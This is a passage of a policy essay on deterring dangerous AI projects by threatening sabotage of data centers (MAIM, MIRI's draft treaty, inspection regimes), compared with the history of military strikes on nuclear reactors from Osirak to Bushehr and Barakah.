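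Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect the danger to come from "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close. Promises would not help much, because Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Governments would instead try to deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that made one.

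The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. But MAIM relies on acting first. In the repeated game between two countries that can attack each other's data centers, retaliation punishes an attack, whereas under MAIM the attack itself punishes a bid for dominance. A developer that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to hold back even if it would never find out who was responsible.

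The proposal includes an escalation ladder that begins with governments spying on rival projects. They can then disrupt a project covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike data centers or the infrastructure that supports them. Hendrycks and Khoja see the early steps partly as a way to communicate. A government can use a small disruption to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If the rival responds by hardening its sites and refusing to talk, other governments learn something about its intentions before any missiles are fired.

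Critics have objected that nobody knows where the lines are. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as one line and want governments to discuss others, but they do not think every line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. They have not specified how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold.

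The threat of attack works only if data centers stay exposed. The largest ones give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. A norm against attacking data centers would protect them much as a bunker would, at least from governments that respected it.

### Why a harmless target makes a more believable threat

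A threat deters only if the rival believes that the government would carry it out. Let *L* be what a government would lose if its rival's project succeeded, and *p* the chance that an attack would prevent that loss. Let *R* be the expected cost of the rival's response, and *B* the cost of harming bystanders, including condemnation abroad and the government's own reluctance to kill civilians. Attacking is worthwhile only if

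pL > R + B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 100, *p* is 0.4 and *R* is 30. If the attack harms no bystanders, the attacker gains 40 and loses 30, so the rival has reason to take the threat seriously. If harm to bystanders (*B*) adds another 20, the attacker loses 50 and the threat looks like a bluff. Radioactive contamination would raise *B* considerably, and it could also raise *R* if affected neighbors joined the response. A data center poses no such hazard, which is an advantage for anyone who wants to use the threat to prevent a race.

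Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend building AI data centers far from cities. DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* reported the idea to the companies that would have to follow it. A missile strike or diesel fire at a remote data center would hurt few people nearby, so distance lowers *B* even further. A government could take this advice without accepting the rest of MAIM, since the advice fits the defender's existing duties under the laws of war.

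Putting a data center in a remote place does not reduce the loss of service from an attack, because customers can depend on a remote campus as heavily as on a nearby one. It also does little to reduce *R*, because a missile that lands on the territory of a nuclear power may bring a severe response even if it kills nobody.

Removing the hazard to bystanders makes a threat to attack easier to believe, but it also lets a government attack on weaker evidence. In the example, a government that would harm bystanders needs a better than even chance that its attack will prevent the loss. If there are no bystanders, a chance of just over 30 percent is enough. That chance depends partly on whether the building really contains the dangerous project.

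### Enforcing a ban by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a more drastic case in *TIME* magazine in 2023. His essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, calls on governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, limit the computing power that anyone may use for training, and lower the limit as algorithms improve. Governments and armed forces would get no exceptions. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Yudkowsky would also have nuclear-armed allies accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was what it took to prevent large training runs.

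MAIM and Yudkowsky's proposal both leave data centers open to attack, but MAIM is meant to preserve a balance between rivals that continue developing AI, while Yudkowsky wants a ban on every country, including those that enforce it. His argument also depends much more on how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can justify a considerable risk of war to prevent it, but if the chance is one percent, an airstrike might be more likely to cause a catastrophe than the data center it targets.

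In 2025, MIRI researchers drafted the idea as a treaty. An early version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and its writers admitted that they were not well versed in international law. The November version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations) and requires approval for runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep their chips at a declared site. One of the 72-chip racks in today's AI data centers would exceed that limit. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so an undeclared cluster at the limit would need almost two years to reach 10²⁴.

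Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions" against a country trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, whether or not it is a member. These range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker would need credible evidence and, except in an emergency, would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to announce what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise neither to retaliate nor to treat a measured action as aggression.

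That promise would reduce the consequences of attacking a member, but a country that never joined has made no such promise. The draft bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter and argues that governments may have to strike first because the danger develops so quickly. A non-member could reply that the Security Council condemned Israel for bombing Osirak.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend keeping data centers away from cities, but the MIRI researchers chose not to. They expect governments could usually shut one down without much collateral damage, and point out that many are already near cities. But they say other agreements might treat AI data centers as military facilities because of the danger the centers could pose.

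### Protection for sites that accept inspection

The MIRI draft implies conditional protection, though it does not guarantee anyone immunity. Members declare their sites, admit inspectors and obey the limits on training, and other members may use force only if they have credible evidence of a violation. This protects sites that follow the rules but not secret ones. The safeguards objection to Israel's 1981 raid rests on the same logic, that governments have little reason to open a nuclear site to inspectors if doing so will not spare it from attack.

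Under this arrangement, hidden projects could still be attacked, which is the part of the threat that MAIM needs most. Governments would also gain something by being open. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and they think the threat of sabotage could be that reason. Refusing inspection would then be a warning sign, though a weak one, because a company might refuse just to protect its trade secrets.

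Inspectors would have to check how owners used their chips as well as count them. Under the MIRI draft, they would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval for every training run above 10²² operations. Each member would update its register of chips at least every 90 days. If members suspected a secret site, the country concerned would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

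The draft is weakest when applied to its two most powerful members, the United States and China, which initially make up its Executive Council. The council must agree by consensus before it orders an inspection of a suspected site, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. A single member, however, may decide that the evidence justifies a strike. The council reviews the strike afterwards, but the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself, because the review also requires consensus. An inspected site's safety would depend mainly on whether rivals could see that it was harmless.

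Inspection also does not cover military use, which matters most once a war has begun. A data center could obey every limit on training while an army used its existing models to plan attacks, and that use could make it a military objective under the ordinary test. Conditional protection is therefore better suited to preventing peacetime strikes on AI projects. To extend it to war, governments would also have to keep military work out of the protected sites.

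### Escalation

A threat may be hard to believe even if carrying it out would spare bystanders. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organization RAND, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In the inequality above, *p* is low and *R* is enormous. Mazarr and two colleagues warned in an earlier RAND critique of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

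The RAND critics also doubt that the threat would deter even a country that believed it. A country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or its rivals destroy it, so it might as well continue and risk an attack. A country that stops voluntarily does keep tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, which it can use for ordinary services, but that matters little if the project could have brought world dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on defenses instead of research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is reasonable, but it implies that governments might have to carry out the threat.

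On escalation, MAIM's proponents mainly reply that critics blame it for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that if superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, the others will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has written a doctrine about it, and that agreed lines and inspections would make their behavior more predictable. *Against racing to AGI* accepts part of this. It argues that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and does not decide whether racing or deterrence is more dangerous. But it adds that the important decision-makers on every side have to understand and believe the threat, and that in a crisis some of them may be unaware of it.

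*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also by MIRI researchers, rates the risks of four possible courses. The ratings are judgments, not measurements.

| Course | Risk of losing control of AI | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Governments slow each other down by threatening sabotage | Medium | High |
| The US government races to dominate AI | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | Medium |
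| Governments agree to halt dangerous AI development | Low | Low |

By these ratings, threatening sabotage reduces the danger from AI compared with light regulation but makes war more likely. The MIRI researchers therefore argue that governments should try to move from such threats to a verified halt. They also point out that security would have to be set precisely in the meantime, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival government to see the project and disrupt it.

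### Mistaken attacks

A government that relies on the threat of sabotage has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centers are poor measures of how close a rival is to superintelligence, because better algorithms may matter just as much and can't be seen in satellite images. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

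The same essay gives an example of the opposite error, in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing program and wrongly concludes that China is racing for superintelligence. American sabotage would then damage ordinary services and might provoke retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* describes a similar mistake, in which a government fires missiles at the wrong data center because its rival has started hiding its most advanced work. Hiding work to protect it from attack could therefore make a mistaken attack more likely.

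If dangerous projects are rare, even good intelligence could produce mostly mistaken attacks. In an invented example, 10 of a rival's 200 large data centers belong to a secret bid for superintelligence. Spies identify 9 of them but also wrongly suspect 19 of the other 190, or 10%. If all 28 suspected sites were attacked, about two-thirds of the strikes would hit ordinary data centers. If inspectors could first clear 17 of those 19, only 2 of the remaining 11 strikes would be mistakes. A government that wants to keep the threat of attack needs inspections to use it sensibly, so conditional protection is more than a concession to the other side.

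AI Frontiers doubts that the United States or China would distinguish consumer data centers from dangerous ones accurately and in time. The original MAIM paper expressed hope that AI could eventually help with inspections, but the tools did not yet exist. A breakthrough might also come too fast for officials to investigate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most forecasts, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If it could happen faster, they suggest drawing the line earlier, which would give rivals more warning but put more ordinary research at risk of sabotage.

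### When the computing spreads out

The predicted shift away from large AI data centers could happen quickly. The November 2025 MIRI draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years. Its developers could then train it without permission on a cluster too small to declare. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as the use of chips, though it concedes that research by a few people on ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

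*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many locations, could make inspection much harder. Threatening attack and offering protection in return for inspection both work best while advanced AI needs large, visible sites. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM may be temporary. They hope it will hold back the most destabilizing projects for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify.

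Mazarr proposes that the United States spread out, conceal and harden its AI computing so that no first strike could cripple it, and that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to preempt each other's progress in AI. This promise would be a protective norm on purely strategic grounds, and neither country would have to stop developing AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient, without restricting the pace of progress. Hendrycks and Khoja think hidden and heavily hardened projects would instead cause panic and uncontrolled escalation.

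The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither country would face a single moment that justified a war, though he concedes that leaders might wrongly believe they faced one. If progress were that gradual, keeping the promise would require little sacrifice. If AI research suddenly accelerated and one country pulled far ahead, the temptation to break the promise would be greatest just when MAIM's supporters think keeping it would do the most harm.

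### Separating training from civilian services

Supporters of protection and supporters of MAIM could agree to keep AI training away from the computers that hospitals, banks and public services depend on. An enemy would then have less reason to attack civilian data centers, as supporters of protection want. Destroying an AI data center would also harm fewer outsiders, which would make MAIM's threat more believable. The MIRI draft already asks members to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computer hardware, to make inspections easier.

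The MIRI researchers and people worried about service loss would find it harder to agree on the number of sites. The researchers want chips in as few places as inspectors need, partly because governments can watch and disable a few sites more easily. People worried about service loss would prefer many sites with backups, so that a single strike could not cut off a whole country's AI services.

Separating AI chips from other computers would also not be enough, because a hospital's AI tools run on AI chips too. To protect the hospital, companies would need separate sites for training new models and for running existing ones. They could no longer move chips between the two as demand changed, and inspectors would have to check that a site registered for running models had not started training them.

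## Whether radiation has restrained attackers

People who want to keep the threat of bombing AI data centers and people who credit radiation with protecting nuclear plants both assume that governments are less willing to bomb a building if the attack would contaminate its surroundings. Attacks on nuclear sites since 1980 only partly support this. Fear of a radiation release has probably protected some running reactors, but it has also given governments a reason to bomb reactors before they start running.

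### The attacks since 1980

| Site and date | State of the fuel | What happened | Attacker's stated reason | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Reactor had never run | Israel destroyed it | Stop an Iraqi bomb | None significant |
| Bushehr, Iran, 1984–87 | Two reactors under construction | Iraq bombed both | Unclear | None significant |
| Tuwaitha, Iraq, 1991 | Small research reactor with used fuel | The US bombed the site | End Iraq's bomb program | None significant |
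| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Reactor close to start-up | Israel destroyed it | None until 2018, then to stop a Syrian bomb | None significant |
| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 2022 | Six reactors with used fuel | Russia captured the plant under fire | Prevent Ukrainian sabotage | None reported |
| Natanz, Fordow and Esfahan, Iran, June 2025 | Uranium, but no running reactor | Israel and the US bombed them | Stop an Iranian bomb | Inside the sites only |
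| Khondab, Iran, June 2025 | Reactor under construction, no nuclear material | Israel bombed it | Stop an Iranian bomb | None expected |
| Bushehr, June 2025 | Running reactor | Spared | – | None |
| Bushehr, 2026 | Running reactor | At least four strikes nearby, plant undamaged | None given | No rise in radiation |
| Barakah, UAE, May 2026 | Running reactors | A drone hit a generator | Nobody claimed the attack | No rise in radiation |

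For the attacks before 2022, the last column follows Carlson, who found that none caused a significant release. The entries for 2025 and 2026 come from IAEA reports.

Except at Tuwaitha, attackers have directly bombed only reactors that had never run. This is consistent with governments fearing a radioactive release, but also with the simpler explanation that a government trying to stop a bomb program wants to act early.

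The clearest exception is Tuwaitha, a research complex near Baghdad that the United States bombed to destroy a weapons program, even though the site held used reactor fuel. The complex included a Soviet-supplied reactor that Iraq had acquired in 1968, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. The reactor was much smaller than a power plant's and held far less radioactive material, which must have made the risk easier to accept. In 2014 Hamas fired rockets at Dimona, the Israeli research reactor widely believed to have made plutonium for Israel's bombs, but missed.

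Russia also took a serious risk at Zaporizhzhia, where its troops fought their way into Europe's largest nuclear plant on March 4, 2022. Shelling damaged several buildings but left the reactors and their safety systems intact. More shelling that August and September hit the spent fuel storage area and the outside power supply, and the plant lost all outside power while one reactor was still running. Because Russia wanted to hold the plant, the reactors' survival is weak evidence that it feared radiation. Its willingness to fight there is better evidence that fear of radiation doesn't always prevent an attack.

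### Osirak and the start-up deadline

Osirak, also at Tuwaitha, was a 70-megawatt research reactor that France was building for Iraq. Iran attacked it in 1980 but hit only secondary buildings. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes.

Israel explained the timing the next day in an announcement reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). Israel's sources had said the reactor would start in either early July or early September. Once it was "hot," the announcement said, "no Government of Israel could contemplate bombing" it, because fallout over Baghdad would have hurt tens of thousands of innocent people. Israel said it would then have had to watch passively while Iraq made atomic bombs.

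The Israeli government said it had also chosen a Sunday so that the 100 to 150 foreign experts would be away, and that none of them was hurt. But according to USC Dornsife, the raid killed a French civilian and ten Iraqi soldiers. Israel had an interest in presenting the attack as humane, so its account needs support from other sources.

An American diplomatic cable of June 1981, published by the National Security Archive (1981), supports the claim that Israel was watching Osirak's start date. The diplomat who wrote it was convinced that Israel had planned a strike in 1980 but shelved it when Iran attacked first. The foreign technicians left after the Iranian raid, which delayed the reactor, and Israel did not revive its plan until they returned in 1981 and start-up looked close again. An Israeli election on June 30 may also have influenced the timing.

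Start-up also mattered for a reason unrelated to fallout, because a running reactor could make plutonium. Reiter collects estimates of how much it could make and says that even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms. The last column below divides 5 kilograms by each estimate.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | about 7.5 months |
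| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

Iraq would then have had to separate the plutonium from the fuel and build a weapon. A government worried only about plutonium could have waited some months after start-up even by Israel's estimate, and years by the CIA's. The radiation danger gave Israel an earlier deadline, which is the best reason to take its explanation seriously.

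Israel probably exaggerated the danger to Baghdad. A 70-megawatt reactor has about 2 percent of the power of a large power reactor, and one that had just started would have accumulated little cesium. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1980, but none of it had been in a running reactor. A government may still hold back from an attack because it overestimates the disaster that would follow, or because it expects the world to blame it heavily for even a small one.

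### What historians make of the raid

Reiter doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium, and French technicians worked there continuously. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used more fuel than normal research, and France could have stopped supplying that fuel.

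Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who thought Iraq could have evaded inspections. Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months after the 1980 Iranian raid, saying the site was unsafe, and it could have blinded surveillance cameras by ordering wartime blackouts. Reiter answers that some French technicians remained during that time and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. He considers foreign technicians on the site every day a stronger safeguard than occasional inspections.

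The raid may also have made Iraq more determined to build a nuclear weapon. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical path. Reiter dates the program earlier, because Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. But Reiter also thinks the attack may have strengthened Saddam's commitment. After the raid, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

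The raid still has prominent defenders. In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years, and Bill Clinton later called the attack "a really good thing." Both judgments depend on what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, which nobody could observe after Israel destroyed it.

Fainberg, in *Osirak and international security*, judged in 1981 that the raid was premature even if Iraq ultimately wanted the bomb. The deadline helps explain why Israel did not wait. The signs of cheating that Reiter describes, such as the movement of uranium rods and unusual fuel use, could have appeared only after the reactor began to run, when, by Israel's own account, it could no longer have attacked.

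### How a hazard can hasten an attack

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a future hazard can make a government attack sooner. A government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its enemy's unfinished reactor is meant for bombs. It rates the harm from those bombs at 100, and the harm from the retaliation and condemnation that would follow a strike at 30. A strike always works. If the government waits a year, it will learn what the reactor is for.

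If a later strike would still cost 30, waiting is better than striking now. The government would attack only in the 40 percent of cases where the reactor was meant for bombs, at an expected cost of 0.4 × 30 = 12. Now suppose that the reactor will be running by then, and that contamination would add 80 to the cost of a strike. The total of 110 is more than the 100 that the bomb program would cost, so the government would not strike even if it had proof. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.4 × 100 = 40, so striking now, at 30, is better.

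| | Strike now | Wait for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A later strike would spread no radiation | 30 | 12 |
| A later strike would spread radiation | 30 | 40 |

Because radiation would protect the reactor from attack next year, the government strikes this year, even though the reactor is more likely than not to be harmless.

*The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, describes this dilemma in Israel's decisions about Iraq and Syria. An early attack risks sanctions and war, and it gives up the chance that diplomacy or a change of regime will solve the problem, as diplomacy did in Libya. But an attacker that waits may find that the reactor has started. In 2007 Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to destroy Syria's reactor at al-Kibar before Israel bombed it itself that September. Syria had built the reactor in secret, so Israel could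 not leave the problem to inspectors, as it arguably could have at Osirak.

AI data centers have no comparable deadline, because running the chips does not make a building more dangerous to bomb. A government that suspects its rival of training a dangerous model can therefore wait for better evidence, though it may still hurry if it thinks the training run is nearly finished. The lack of radiation removes one reason to spare a site, but also one reason to bomb it on suspicion.

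### Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025. At Natanz, it destroyed an electrical substation, the main power supply building, and the emergency power supply with its backup generators. Grossi told the IAEA board that the loss of power may have damaged the underground centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium (IAEA, *Update on Developments in Iran*, 2025). At an operating nuclear power plant like Bushehr, the same attack could have caused a meltdown.

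Israel also damaged four buildings at Esfahan, where Iran converted uranium and made reactor fuel, and later struck six more, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (3)* (2025). The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025) confirmed that American aircraft bombed Esfahan, Natanz and the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on the night of June 21–22. Neither Israel nor the United States attacked Bushehr.

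They also spared the Tehran research reactor, though Israel bombed a building in the capital where Iran made and tested centrifuge rotors. Israel did hit the reactor at Khondab, which had no fuel in it. Israel's choices exactly match which reactors were fueled. But Khondab was a heavy-water reactor, well suited to making plutonium, so Israel had a stronger military reason to destroy it as well as less radiation to fear.

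As at Natanz, the IAEA received no reports of higher radiation levels outside the other sites, but it relied on information from Iran's regulator. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (7)* (2025) also used independent data from a 48-country monitoring network, and reported that radiation levels across the Gulf region stayed normal. The network would have detected an important release from a damaged power reactor.

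On June 19, an Israeli military official mistakenly told the media that Israel had attacked Bushehr. Israel quickly retracted the statement. The next day Grossi told the Security Council that countries in the region had contacted him directly over the previous few hours to express concern about the plant.

### The strikes near Bushehr in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, and this time the fighting came much closer to the plant. On March 17, a strike destroyed a structure 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. The head of Rosatom, the Russian state company that built the plant, said the reactor was operating at the time.

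By April 4, Iran had reported four such incidents. In the last, a fragment killed a guard and the blast affected a building on the site, according to UN News' *UN nuclear agency chief ‘deeply concerned’ by reports of latest attack* (2026). Grossi pointed out that auxiliary buildings may contain vital safety equipment. The IAEA then used satellite images to confirm several impacts near the plant, one only 75 meters from the edge of the site, according to Tanna's *IAEA confirms impact of recent strikes near Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant* (2026). The plant itself was undamaged.

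Grossi said the strikes posed "a very real danger to nuclear safety and must stop," according to Daily Sabah's *IAEA warns US-Israel strikes near Iran nuclear plant ‘must stop’* (2026). His strongest language was about a hit on an operating reactor. He called that the "reddest line" in nuclear safety in an interview reported in Fox News' *UN nuclear chief warns strike near Iran nuclear plant risks reddest line* (2026).

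Attackers continued to strike Iran's other nuclear sites directly. Natanz was attacked on March 21. On March 27, strikes put the heavy-water plant at Khondab out of operation, and Iran reported a strike on the Ardakan plant, which makes yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium ore, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026). Neither attack led to reports of higher radiation outside the sites. Israel claimed responsibility for the Khondab strike and said it targeted plutonium production for weapons, according to WRTV's *Israel claims responsibility for strikes on Iranian nuclear-linked sites* (2026). Iran counts 17 waves of American and Israeli strikes on its inspected nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026, according to Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes* (2026).

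The pattern continued when an interim peace deal collapsed in July. An Iranian provincial official said an American strike had targeted the perimeter of the Bushehr plant, and that the day's other targets included a military base in a nearby town (L'Orient Today, *Iran official says US strike targeted perimeter of nuclear plant*). When reporters asked the American military about Bushehr, it referred them to a list of targets that did not include the plant (PBS, *U.S. and Iran exchange intensifying fire across the Mideast*). Grossi said on July 10 that the IAEA had not observed or confirmed any attack on the plant itself, only in its vicinity (Today.Az, *IAEA*, 2026).

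Iranian officials had good reason to publicize danger to the plant, but they did not always do so. A week after Grossi spoke, the Iranian state channel Press TV published *No enemy strike hit Bushehr nuclear plant; media claims unfounded* (2026), which rejected an Al Jazeera report that American strikes had damaged the reactor complex. The denial makes a concealed direct hit less likely, though Iran may also have wanted to avoid panic.

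The attackers may have been aiming at air defenses or military bases near the plant, or some weapons may have missed their targets. If they chose targets a few hundred meters from a running reactor, they accepted some risk of an accident. Fear of radiation would then have limited which targets they chose, but it would not have kept their weapons a safe distance from the reactor.

The drone strike on Barakah on May 17 came closer to causing the loss of power that Grossi fears. It hit a generator outside the plant's inner security perimeter, and one of the four reactors relied on diesel power for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). David Dalton reported in *Radiation Levels Normal After Barakah Nuclear Plant Drone Attack, Says IAEA* (2026) that the drone was one of three that entered the UAE from the direction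 of its western border. That day, nobody claimed the attack and the UAE did not blame anyone, according to News On AIR's *UAE* (2026).

If the drone's operators meant to hit the generator, they accepted a danger that American and Israeli forces appear to have avoided at Bushehr. But if they were aiming at something else, the strike is weak evidence of what they thought about radiation.

### Other reasons to spare Bushehr

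A government might leave Bushehr alone because attacking it would do little to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Iran enriched uranium at Natanz and Fordow, while Bushehr makes electricity with fuel that Russia supplies. In the months before June 2026, Bushehr was also the only declared Iranian nuclear site that IAEA inspectors could visit, and they had not regained access to any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025. The sites with the most military value were also the ones where an attack would release the least radiation, so comparing them with Bushehr cannot show whether military value or radiation danger mattered more.

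The nuclear plant's low value for weapons cannot fully explain attackers' restraint. By July 2026, both sides were attacking civilian infrastructure that millions of people relied on, according to Fortune (2026), and American targets appeared to include bridges. A gas plant with the nuclear plant's 915-megawatt capacity would have been an attractive target in such a campaign.

The risk of fallout on the attacker's own partners is a more convincing reason for restraint. Bushehr is on the Gulf coast, about 480 miles south of Tehran. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, warned in April that fallout "will end life in GCC capitals, not Tehran," according to Shafaq News' *Iran* (2026). The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) includes several close partners of the United States. Araghchi was exaggerating, but a radioactive release into the Gulf could threaten countries that get their drinking water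 from the sea, and American forces have bases in the region.

This explanation is a version of the claim that radiation protects reactors, but it predicts different behavior. A government that cared only about its partners would be more willing to bomb a reactor the farther it was from them, whereas one that cared about Iranian civilians would be just as reluctant to bomb a reactor deep inside Iran. Israel and the United States also spared the Tehran research reactor, where the people at risk were mainly Iranians. That is only a partial test, because the reactor had limited military value and killing large numbers of people in the capital would have brought severe condemnation whatever the attackers felt about the victims.

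The diplomatic consequences of bombing Bushehr could include a quarrel with Russia, whose specialists help run the plant and are building two more reactors there. About 480 Russian employees were still at the site in mid-March. By August, Rosatom was planning to bring the number back to 100 by the fall, according to Press TV's *Russia's Rosatom plans to increase staff at Iran’s Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). Far fewer Russians were therefore at risk when heavy fighting resumed in July, yet nobody bombed the reactor, so fear of killing many Russians was probably not the main restraint. Fear of angering Russia by destroying the plant might still have been the main one.

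The radiation explanation fits the two unfinished reactors less well, because they have no used fuel. In *Construction at the Bushehr Nuclear Plant Was Not Interrupted by the Fighting* (Karymova, 2026), the site's construction chief told Russian state media that work continued through the war. If radiation were the only reason for restraint, one might expect attackers to bomb these reactors before they began operating. But they stand beside a running reactor, so a strike on them could cause the accident that the attackers wanted to avoid. Attackers also had other reasons to leave them alone, since the reactors have little value for weapons and Russians are building them.

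Sorting the cases by fuel and by suspected use for weapons shows where the evidence is thin.

| | Reactor had never run | Reactor had used fuel |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspected weapons use** | Osirak, al-Kibar and Khondab: bombed | Tuwaitha: bombed; Dimona: rockets missed |
| **Mainly for electricity** | Bushehr in the 1980s: bombed; Bushehr's new reactors in 2026: spared | Bushehr in 2025–26: spared; Zaporizhzhia: captured; Barakah: generator hit |

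Bushehr's history is the most useful comparison in the lower row. Iraq bombed the site repeatedly before either reactor had run, while the United States and Israel did not directly hit the working reactor. However, the attackers, the wars and the accuracy of the weapons differed. Osirak avoids some of these problems because Israel described how it would treat the same reactor before and after start-up, but nobody could test that promise after Israel destroyed the reactor.

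Tuwaitha and Dimona are the best cases for telling whether attackers are restrained by fear of radiation or simply lack a military reason to attack, since both sites had used fuel and a suspected link to weapons. Attackers struck Tuwaitha despite the radiation danger. The rockets that Hamas fired at Dimona show only that an armed group was willing to try. International SOS's *IAEA monitoring recent developments at nuclear-related sites, no abnormal radiation levels detected* (2026) says that on March 21, 2026, the IAEA was also monitoring reports of strikes near Dimona, but had no indication of damage to the research center, and that neighboring countries reported normal radiation. It is unclear whether those weapons missed the reactor or were never aimed at it.

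All the fueled reactors with a suspected link to weapons were small. No government has had to decide whether to bomb a large running reactor that it believed was making material for an enemy's bombs. Radiation would be most likely to deter an attacker in that case, but the attacker would also have the most to gain.

### How strong the norm looks now

The former American diplomat Steven Hendrix argued in Diplomatic Courier in July 2026 that the norm against attacking civilian nuclear facilities is weakening. He thinks that repeated fighting near reactors makes them look like ordinary targets even if no radiation escapes, and that governments will respond by hiding their nuclear work and limiting inspections. The norm now gives enrichment sites little protection. The United States joined the unanimous vote to condemn Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981, but in 2025 it bombed three nuclear sites.

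The norm against directly hitting a running power reactor looks stronger. Attackers openly claim strikes on sites they connect with weapons, as Israel did at Khondab, but nobody claimed the strike on Barakah, and Israel quickly withdrew its false claim about Bushehr. Governments seem to expect an attack on a running power plant to be hard to defend in public. Their silence about particular incidents is weaker evidence, since they would also have nothing to claim if a weapon had gone astray.

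The protection is much less reliable for the equipment that keeps such a plant safe. Weapons have landed 350 meters from one reactor and forced another onto emergency power, with no known penalty for those responsible. A norm based on the danger of radiation should also cover power lines and generators, but attackers seem to have applied it more narrowly, mainly to the reactor itself.

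## What the 2026 strikes on data centers did to civilians

Governments that avoided hitting a running reactor in 2026 struck data centers directly, and often admitted it. Their attacks test the claim that bombing a data center does no harm beyond the site. Nobody has reported that a damaged data center poisoned people nearby, though hardly anyone seems to have checked. But people far from the buildings, some in other countries, lost access to payments, taxis, email and the internet.

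### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

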